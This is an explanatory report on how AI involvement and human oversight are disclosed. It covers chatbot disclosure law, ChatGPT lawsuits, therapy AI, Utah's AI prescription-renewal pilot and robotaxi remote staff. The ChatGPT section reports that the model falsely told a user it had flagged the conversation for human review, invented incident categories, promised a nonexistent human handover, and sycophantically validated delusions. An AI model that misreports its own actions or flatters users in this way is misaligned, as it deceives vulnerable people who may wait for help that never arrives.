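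The repeated reminders address a problem specific to companion chatbots, whose users may know at first that they are talking to software but lose sight of it over a long relationship. The reminders also interrupt the fiction, which Gausen and colleagues designed their rule to avoid. An honest answer on request may be enough for an adult who has chosen the fiction, but it is less clear that it is enough for a child.

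Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act is broader and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, meaning the developers of AI systems, must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where that fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to certain systems used in law enforcement.

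Gausen and colleagues complain that the European and Californian rules give developers little guidance on disclosure during a conversation. A notice on the opening screen helps users who read it, but it may not help someone who asks 40 messages later whether the chatbot is human and gets a false answer.

### Whether labels change anything

People often already know they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment run in the week before Article 50 began to apply. In it, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the bot's instructions, including the order to persuade them and conceal that goal.

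| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, 98–99% of people knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The label gave them no new information, so its lack of effect is unsurprising. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. Learning what the bot was trying to do did make people more resistant.

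Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment used a fluent campaign bot in an online survey, and a developer could plausibly argue that it fell under the "obvious" exception. People are much less certain in other settings. In a survey of 503 British adults for *RealityTest*, 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. A label saying that a bot is an AI is more useful to these people than to the experiment's participants, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that it will also make people more critical of what the bot tells them.

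In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) fears that labels can backfire by deepening users' trust, perhaps because a system that admits to being an AI looks honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found little sign of this, as their label had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the bot or how manipulative they found it. But warmth is not the same as trust, and they studied one short conversation about politics. Krook is mainly worried about therapy chatbots that people confide in for months, whose users can become dependent on them even while knowing they are AIs. Krook also cites an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which some users thought a chatbot was human even though it had been identified as a chatbot.

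A different weakness of answering on request is that somebody has to ask. Gausen and colleagues concede that it cannot help people who never suspect an AI, such as a parent who hears a clone of their child's voice begging for ransom money. They hope public campaigns will teach people to ask. A notice at the start of the conversation protects people who don't think to ask, but a criminal will leave it out. An honest service should use both methods because they protect different people.

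### A true answer that leaves out the supervisor

When a chatbot says "I am an AI", users learn what is writing the replies, but not whether a person is reading along or could step in. The health system's chatbot and the telecoms bot Lisa, both from the previous section, truthfully introduced themselves as software. Only Lisa had staff behind it, but customers could not tell that from the introduction alone.

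The tests of identity disclosure don't cover human oversight. None of the 20 questions in *Disclosure by Design* is about whether anyone is supervising the chat. *RealityTest* classifies "Will you personally be handling my case?" as a question about the service rather than about identity.

Human supervision is also harder for a model to report accurately than the fact that it is an AI. It is an AI wherever it runs, so a developer can train it to always give that answer. But whether a nurse or a support agent is watching varies between deployers, and sometimes from hour to hour, so the model has no sound basis for an answer unless the deployer supplies that information.

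## ChatGPT's false reports that people were reviewing a conversation

A model with no information about human review can still describe it confidently and in detail. In May 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that it had reported their conversation to its developer, OpenAI, and that people there would review it, but ChatGPT had no way to report anything.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks had spent about three weeks and 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and communications. His lawyers' *Amended Complaint* against OpenAI says he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. His belief began to weaken when Google's Gemini estimated that there was almost no chance his discoveries were real.

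He then asked ChatGPT to report itself. According to the complaint, it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another exchange, it said his distressed language had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he demanded proof, it said OpenAI's safety teams would review the session by hand, and it listed the incident's categories, including psychological harm and "false technical validation".

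Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler understood ChatGPT didn't have this ability, but its claims were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added it. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not. According to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, Adler also wrote that ChatGPT cannot see the system OpenAI uses to flag conversations.

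ChatGPT's claim to have raised a flag manually was therefore false. Its claim about an automatic flag could have been true, since OpenAI does scan conversations, but ChatGPT had no way to check.

Adler also ran OpenAI's safety classifiers, programs that score text for a particular trait, on one of Brooks's conversations. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validating him and 86% for unwavering agreement. These figures are hard to interpret without the rates for ordinary conversations, which the complaint doesn't give. But they suggest OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the problem. Adler told Nolan that the tool's signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

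Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support desk, which did have human staff. The complaint says he had to send several emails to get past the automated replies. A support agent then admitted that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler says most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, with advice on personalisation settings, and that support didn't pass the case to the safety team. Adler thinks users know that AI makes mistakes but hope there are "humans watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". Many patients in the hospital chatbot survey believed much the same.

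OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for instance by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks. The statement doesn't mention the invented reports.

### How a model can report an action it never took

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. Its training text presumably includes many exchanges where a customer complains and an employee promises to pass the complaint on. When Brooks complained and asked for a report, a similar promise was a likely continuation. An employee who makes this promise can also open a ticket, but a model can learn to produce the same words without having any ticket system.

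Developers then train the model on human feedback to make its predictions more useful, as Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues explain in an account for psychiatrists. People rating an answer can see whether it is polite and responsive, but they often can't see whether a report arrived anywhere, so a convincing false promise may earn as much reward as a true one. The Brooks complaint cites an April 2025 update in which OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that this had weakened its protection against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. It said it had rolled the update back, but according to the complaint, this didn't prevent what happened to Brooks.

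A model can take a real action only through a function that the surrounding software provides, such as one that sends a conversation to a reviewer. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software carries it out, and the result comes back into the conversation. ChatGPT had no such function for human review, so the software displayed ChatGPT's announcement to Brooks like any other sentence. Nothing checked it against a record of reports sent.

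Asking for proof probably made things worse, because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. ChatGPT had already claimed to have filed a report, so describing the report in more detail was consistent with that claim. It produced the severity level and incident categories by the same process as the original claim, even though they looked like evidence. This could happen without any intention to deceive. The explanation shows how ChatGPT could make such a statement, but not which part of its training mattered most in Brooks's case.

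### A promise that a human would take over

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025, and his parents are suing OpenAI. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera of CNN reviewed excerpts from his chats. They report that early that month, after a message that suggested he was at risk, ChatGPT wrote "i'm letting a human take over from here", described this person as trained to support him, and told him to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT replied that it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

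The parents' *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the handover was "a complete fiction" and that ChatGPT contacted nobody. It relies partly on ChatGPT's retraction, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT could have made up its explanation too. If the message did appear automatically, OpenAI may have built a safety feature that promised a handover to a person but could not provide one. But the message's informal, lower-case style matches the rest of the chat, which suggests that the model wrote it.

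A false promise like this can be dangerous even if the chatbot soon withdraws it, because someone at risk may wait instead of calling a crisis line.

OpenAI told CNN that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

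### The human review OpenAI does run

People at OpenAI do read some conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour for signs of harm or rule-breaking. Trained reviewers then assess what the systems flagged, looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation, or find that the user has broken the rules, which can lead to a ban. Cases can also reach OpenAI through reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

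This is AI-assisted supervision, in which the software largely decides what the humans see. A conversation like Brooks's can go unread if no classifier connected to the review team is built to detect its particular problem. ChatGPT promised Shamblin that a human would join the chat and answer, but none of the powers that OpenAI describes allows a reviewer to do this.

The rules have changed since Brooks's case. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI "may refer" imminent threats to the police, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* says that in cases of self-harm, ChatGPT offered sympathy and hotline numbers, and OpenAI did not automatically refer the cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

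By April 2026, the wording on imminent and credible threats to others had become "we notify law enforcement". The criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target or a time.

OpenAI also uses human reviewers in self-harm cases, but to alert relatives or friends rather than the police. Since autumn 2025, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert when the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In May 2026 OpenAI launched a similar option for adults, who can nominate one person for it to alert. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that a trained person will review every alert before it goes out, ideally within an hour, so the reviewer is in the loop. An hour is a long time for someone in immediate danger, however, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

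In 2025, ChatGPT also began passing messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a different AI model, with no human reviewer involved. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that it wasn't particularly clear to users when this happened.

How much users learn about human review depends on the reason for it. OpenAI's moderation policy says the company "may" notify people when it takes action against them, but it doesn't promise notice of a review that ends without action. For the Trusted Contact feature, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the user gets a notice when a chat is flagged for human review, and that the chat will not go to a reviewer if no notice appears. This assurance covers only that feature, so a user who has had no notice can't be sure that nobody has read the chat for another reason.

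OpenAI's descriptions of its classifiers and reviewers don't include hit rates, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous conversations either misses.

### The account that OpenAI closed and reopened

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 alleges that a real human review made things worse. The plaintiff, who uses the name Jane Doe, says that her former boyfriend stalked her and used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, some of which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Her *Complaint* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

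- 28 August 2025: OpenAI closes the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appeals, and OpenAI upholds the ban the same day, saying that it has carefully reviewed the account.
- 29 August: OpenAI tells him that it "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restores his access.
- 13 November: Doe reports him to OpenAI and asks for a permanent ban.
- 14 November: a reply signed only with a first name calls her report "extremely serious and troubling" and says that OpenAI is reviewing it. She hears nothing more.
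- January 2026: police arrest the man. He faces charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and is later found unfit to stand trial.

The complaint alleges that an automated system closed the account and that a human member of the safety team decided to reopen it. Doe has no direct access to the man's chats and knows of these events from emails he copied to her. The email restoring his account is signed only "The OpenAI team", so it doesn't show who made the decision.

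The complaint also says that the account the reviewer examined contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But Doe received the screenshot of that title around 25 September, four weeks after the account reopened, so the conversation may not have existed in August.

If Doe is right, the reviewer overrode a correct decision by the machine and undid a ban that might have protected her. This reviewer had the power to change the outcome, which many supervisors lack. In an approval log, the decision would count towards the override rate, which a company could cite as evidence that its reviewers think for themselves.

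The reviewer may also have correctly found nothing about weapons and cleared the flag without asking whether the man was dangerous in some other way. According to the complaint, he was obsessed with a supposed cure for sleep apnoea. The later charges suggest that he was dangerous, but they don't show that the weapons label was accurate.

Doe's own report gave OpenAI another chance to act, this time with information from someone who knew the man. OpenAI promised to review the report but, according to the complaint, took no action. A promise of review from a company's support desk can apparently be empty too, although the desk, unlike ChatGPT, has colleagues who could carry out the review.

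### What a truthful answer would require

ChatGPT could have answered Brooks honestly without any new technology, by saying that it could not contact OpenAI and telling him how to do so himself. To say truthfully that it has requested a review, a model needs a working function that sends the conversation to staff. To say what happened next, it also needs access to the result. The difference between "submitted", "opened by a reviewer" and "closed without action" matters to someone waiting for help, so a model that can confirm only that a report was submitted should not say that anybody is reading it.

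The model also needs training not to claim more than the record supports. Functions sometimes fail, and a model that habitually reassures people could then give the same false report that Brooks received. Developers could test for this in a way similar to the way *RealityTest* tested whether models admit to being an AI. They could ask the model "Has a person read this?" with the function working, broken or missing, and compare each answer with the log.

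Trusted Contact provides a small part of what is needed. Users can ask ChatGPT to check their trusted contact status, so ChatGPT can access at least one relevant fact about the account. But automated monitoring starts the review, and OpenAI describes no way for the user or the model to request one.

A company may have good reasons not to offer review on request. Jutla and colleagues cite 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 10,000 of them asked for a review each week, OpenAI would have 80,000 conversations to read, some perhaps as long as Brooks's. OpenAI may also want to keep some reviews secret, since a user planning an attack could cover their tracks if they learned that somebody was reading the chat. In both situations, the model can still truthfully say that it can't start a review and doesn't know whether one is under way.

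## Therapy and medical chat with clinicians in charge

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks and Zane Shamblin that people were involved in their conversations when no one was. In therapy and medicine, a person usually is involved and signs the message or prescription, but an AI may have done most of the work, and the patient can't easily tell.

### Koko's volunteers and GPT-3

Koko is a non-profit service where people in distress ask for support and other users volunteer to write back. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He put the number of messages at about 30,000 in the thread, which Upcarta's *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* reproduces. According to Gizmodo, volunteers could have "Koko Bot" draft a reply, then edit, send or reject it. They were in the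 loop, since no draft went out until a volunteer sent it.

Messages the AI wrote under supervision got significantly higher ratings than those people wrote alone, and response times halved. Morris gave a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but with tens of thousands of messages, even a trivial gap can produce a p-value that low. Faster replies may also have raised the ratings, and nobody rated the drafts that volunteers threw away. The ratings also don't show how much the volunteers supervised the AI. Measuring that would require data on how often they changed or rejected a draft and how long they looked at it first.

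According to Gizmodo Australia, Morris said that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up and that AI-assisted replies were labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Kowatek's news report *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users* objects that the label did not explain what Koko Bot was. Even a reader who knew would have learned only that an AI had some part in the message, because the label would have been the same whether a volunteer rewrote every line or pressed "send" after a second.

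Morris told Gizmodo that Koko ended the experiment after a few days, despite the ratings, because it "felt kind of sterile". Morris had also tweeted that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them, which many readers took as an admission that recipients hadn't known. Morris called this a misunderstanding. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the medical ethicist Art Caplan, who said that anyone who wanted to set back AI in mental health should "start exactly this way".

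### Therapists who didn't tell their clients

Koko at least labelled its use of AI. In September 2025 the journalist Laurie Clarke described in MIT Technology Review how clients had caught their therapists using ChatGPT without telling them. One therapist accidentally shared his screen during a video session, and the client watched him type the client's words into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Another client, whose dog had died, received a warm message of condolence with the AI's note about its "human, heartfelt" tone still at the top. Both clients found out through a therapist's mistake. More careful therapists would not have been caught, so these cases don't show how common the practice is.

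Therapists have a motive not to disclose that they use AI to write replies. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from an AI. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave more than 6,000 participants AI-written replies and told some of them that a human had written the replies. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, but the effect shrank when they suspected, unprompted, that the human had used AI.

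The same words comfort people less when they know an AI helped write them. The drop in ratings is evidence that people care whether an AI was involved, though one could also conclude that disclosure does harm. A grieving client values a message partly because somebody took the time to think about them. A therapist who hides the AI's help gets credit for attention the client may not have received.

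### How Utah's AI renews prescriptions

In January 2026, the start-up Doctronic began using an AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, a step beyond drafting messages. It did so under a scheme that lets the state suspend certain rules while it tests a technology. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

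A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working, and decides whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must pass the patient to a physician if the case is complicated or the information conflicts, and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

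How much a physician sees of the rest depends on the phase:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review of renewals |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | All, before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | The next 1,000 | All, but afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

Under the agreement, physicians must review renewals for the first 250 patients across the whole list of drugs. Medical Economics (2026) incorrectly reported that they had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The list has 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so 250 patients is little more than one per drug on average. Since common drugs will take up most of the requests, some drugs may never come up in phase one. Rare mistakes may not come up either. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 78% chance that none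 of 250 renewals was dangerous.

Besides the test based on the number of patients, Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it can leave phase one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Only phase one puts a physician in the loop for every renewal. In phase two, a physician may discover a mistake after the patient has taken the first tablets, and in phase three no physician reads most of the renewals. Pharmacists are a check throughout, because Doctronic must tell them that a renewal came from an AI and they can refer it to a physician, although they did not hear the patient's answers.

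Phase two may be less strict than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires a review of every case. Either the report is wrong or the state has amended the plan, which it can do in writing.

### What the agreement rates measure

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about. In May the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, and for every 1,000 requests they work out like this:

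- The AI recommended renewal in 720 cases and passed 280 to a physician.
- Physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 65.
- Physicians thought that about 87 of the 280 referrals were overly cautious.

A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually thought the request unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one physician accepted the AI's recommendation 97% of the time, which would leave about 22 of the 720 where neither did.

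This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because a second physician may overturn the first's objection, but nobody rechecks the first's mistaken approval. Both physicians also judge the case on the information the AI collected. If the AI never asked about a patient's dizzy spells, both can read the same history and agree that it supports a renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, points out that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but the same gap in the history could mislead the AI and both physicians.

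The reviewing physicians also work for Doctronic, which is a reason to want someone else to check, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The agreement doesn't require planting errors to test whether these physicians catch a bad renewal. The rate at which physicians agree with the tool is roughly the reverse of an override rate and has the same weakness. The American College of Physicians similarly objects that agreement alone doesn't show the tool is safe to use independently.

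About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and the physicians as minor to moderate at most. But the office had only two monthly reports by then and no robust evidence of benefits. The state has since taken one drug off the list.

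The AI may not stay this cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state is in no hurry for that change, but if it happens, the earlier agreement rates will have come from a more cautious system than the one patients are using.

### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that a refill is a medical decision, because a physician may need to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the request.

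The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a fair defence of phase one, but the purpose of phase one is to find out whether the state can drop that review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Physicians may also give ordinary refills little thought. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more thorough than current practice. The pilot could test this by giving the same requests to physicians working without the AI, but agreement between the AI and its own reviewers can't show whether the AI is more thorough.

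Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". The original agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) said the pilot was still operating under an agreement with the state. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

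### A prescriber who may not have read the prescription

One clause in the agreement deserves more attention than it has had. Utah promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. From phase two onwards, then, a prescription can carry the name of a physician who has not looked at it. The clause partly protects the clinician from becoming a moral crumple zone, which seems fair to someone who had no part in the decision, but the patient still sees a doctor's name. (Patients keep their right to sue.)

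Before handling a prescription renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are talking to generative AI, how it will use their data, and where to complain. The required notice doesn't cover whether a physician will read the renewal, who that physician is, or whether they will read it before or after the pharmacy gets the order. Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes, but the agreement gives patients no right to see the log, and it exempts the AI from a telehealth rule on giving patients their medical records.

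### Laws that reserve therapy for people

Several states have decided that therapy should stay with licensed humans, who may use AI as an aid. Illinois passed the best-known of these laws in August 2025. Therapists there may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but an AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. According to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), Rhode Island's S 2197 likewise bars AI from replacing therapeutic functions but lets it support care.

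The therapist who fed a client's words to ChatGPT and repeated its answers would probably have broken the Illinois law, but Koko probably would not have, because the law exempts peer support. In neither case could the recipient have told from the message that AI was involved. The law's consent rule covers recorded and transcribed sessions, so it does little for a client who suspects that AI wrote a therapist's text message.

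Experts disagree on whether a human must always be involved. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman says one must. The law professor Hank Greely would drop the requirement once an AI's promoters had proved that it did at least as well without a human. Nicholas Jacobson thinks no generative AI is ready to work without human involvement. His team's trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot had strong results, but people were monitoring the chatbot, so the trial couldn't show how safe it would be without them.

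California relies more on disclosure. Since January 2025, under a law known as AB 3030, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a human. But they can leave out the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, presumably because a clinician who reviews a message takes responsibility for it. Khan warns that under exemptions of this type "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". A clinic could drop the notice from 50 messages after a clinician had only skimmed them. The patients who received them might not learn that AI was used or that a clinician had reviewed the messages.

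Utah at first required licensed professionals to disclose their use of generative AI prominently and in advance, as McDermott Will & Emery's *How the Utah AI Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* explains. A 2025 amendment narrowed the duty to high-risk uses, which include personalised medical and mental-health advice.

Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 489, has barred AI systems' advertising and design from using any term that implies a licensed person is providing the care. That should cover the "neurosurgeon" in Diep's experiment, who invented a medical education. The law is much less useful against a service that employs physicians. In phase three, Doctronic could truthfully advertise physician oversight to patients whose renewals no physician will look at.

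### Utah's attempt to define a real review

A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 tackles this problem directly. Nonalgorithmic reports that it defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before that output reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Five things do not count:

- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest
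- reviews that happen once the patient already has the result
- sign-offs that merely confirm that the software worked or that somebody filled in the paperwork
- arrangements that treat a clinician's silence as approval
- reviews by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case

Under this definition, phase one of the Doctronic pilot could qualify if the physicians have enough time and information. Phase two would fail because the review comes too late, and phase three would fail because the review covers only a sample. The draft would allow systems that don't qualify to operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as Doctronic does now. No agreement could waive liability for malpractice, and the company controlling the AI could face malpractice claims just as a doctor can.

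The last item on the list is the hardest to enforce, because somebody has to decide how many outputs are too many. The draft also gives reviewers a reason to accept the AI's outputs, because it presumes that a clinician who acts on a wrong output has met the standard of care unless a reasonable provider could have detected the error. Juries may give them another. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the story included no AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms lowered the share siding with the patient to 49%, so publishing an AI's error rate might make it safer for a clinician to disagree with it.

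The draft would also require hospitals to record, for each AI tool, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review it. That policy covers the tool as a whole, but a patient wants to know whether a clinician reviewed a particular message. Answering that would require a record of the reviewer's name, when they opened the message, and what the AI had written. Doctronic already logs what the AI writes.

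## Robotaxis and other automatic services that depend on unseen staff

The big American robotaxi operators all employ remote staff for situations the software can't resolve. Passengers see an empty driver's seat and may not know that anyone is helping the car, whereas a patient in Utah at least sees a doctor's name on the prescription, even if no doctor has read it.

### How remote assistance works

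In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a pool of remote workers it calls agents. When a car meets an ambiguous scene, its software sends a request to an agent with the right training. The agent may simply check whether the car is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The software compares the answer with the car's sensor data and can follow it, delay acting on it or reject it. Waymo's letter to the US Senate describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent then returns to the pool.

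Other companies' methods differ a little. A Motional car stops and sends a worker its proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or replaces it with another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's workers can approve manoeuvres the car isn't pre-approved to make.

May Mobility's workers seem to be in the loop for unusual manoeuvres, which need their approval. Waymo's agents mostly aren't in the loop, because the car usually resolves its question before they answer. They aren't really on the loop either, since Waymo doesn't ask them to watch the cars for trouble. The software checks their advice, which is the reverse of most human oversight.

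California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules for self-driving vehicles, defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all" of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. Of the seven companies that wrote to the Senate, only Tesla said its staff may drive remotely. They can take control only after trying everything else and when the car is stationary or barely moving, and they can't exceed 10 mph.

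Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get out of a lane on a fast road. This comes close to remote driving, though Waymo doesn't consider it that. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

### Senator Markey's investigation

On 3 February 2026, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven self-driving vehicle companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Aurora makes self-driving trucks, and the others work mainly on passenger or delivery vehicles. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of its remote agents were in the Philippines. Markey published the results of his inquiry on 31 March in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

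None of the seven companies said how often its staff help the cars. They were more open about who the staff are:

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driver's licence | One-way delay between car and worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms (worst case 500) |
| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
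| Nuro | US | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | US | US | Worst case 333 ms |

Training and working conditions vary too. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, and Waymo retrains its agents every six months. May Mobility's workers get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

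Markey's office treats delay as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. That matters for Tesla, which gave no figure for its delay. It matters less when a worker advises a stopped car, because reading the question and replying takes seconds. Waymo argues that network quality matters more than distance, noting that its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office points out that the overseas delay is still two-thirds longer. Both are right, but the extra tenth of a second is probably not the main risk of using staff abroad. Whether they know American road rules seems more important, and Waymo says it trains them on local rules.

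The companies give several reasons for not disclosing how often staff help. Waymo considers the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and that the raw number is "not material" to understanding performance because the car resolves most of its questions before an agent replies. May Mobility says that its rate keeps changing and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead people. Nuro cites security and privacy. Tesla doesn't answer the question in its letter, but claims trade secrecy at the end.

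Motional did offer one statistic, that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the software has become better at getting around them, but the figures are shares of a total that could have gone up or down.

The competitive worry is plausible, because a rival could learn something from a detailed breakdown by city and type of problem, but it is a weaker reason for withholding a single yearly average. Markey (2026) concedes in a letter to the road safety regulator that remote assistance isn't inherently unsafe and may be a valuable backup. A company could therefore disclose that it uses remote assistance often without conceding that its cars are dangerous.

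### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Without a rate, people have used the number of agents instead. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though some of those cars will be parked or charging.

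Human Progress (2026) quotes a commentator who takes this as "hard data" that the system handles the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The ratio rules out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars, because 70 people can't drive a fleet of that size. It is much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help.

Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is at most 106 seconds of human attention per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. If a typical answer took ten seconds, the agents could answer roughly one request per mile. The same headcount is also consistent with one request every hundred miles, with agents waiting for most of their shift. Cars that need help that rarely are far more independent than cars that need it every mile.

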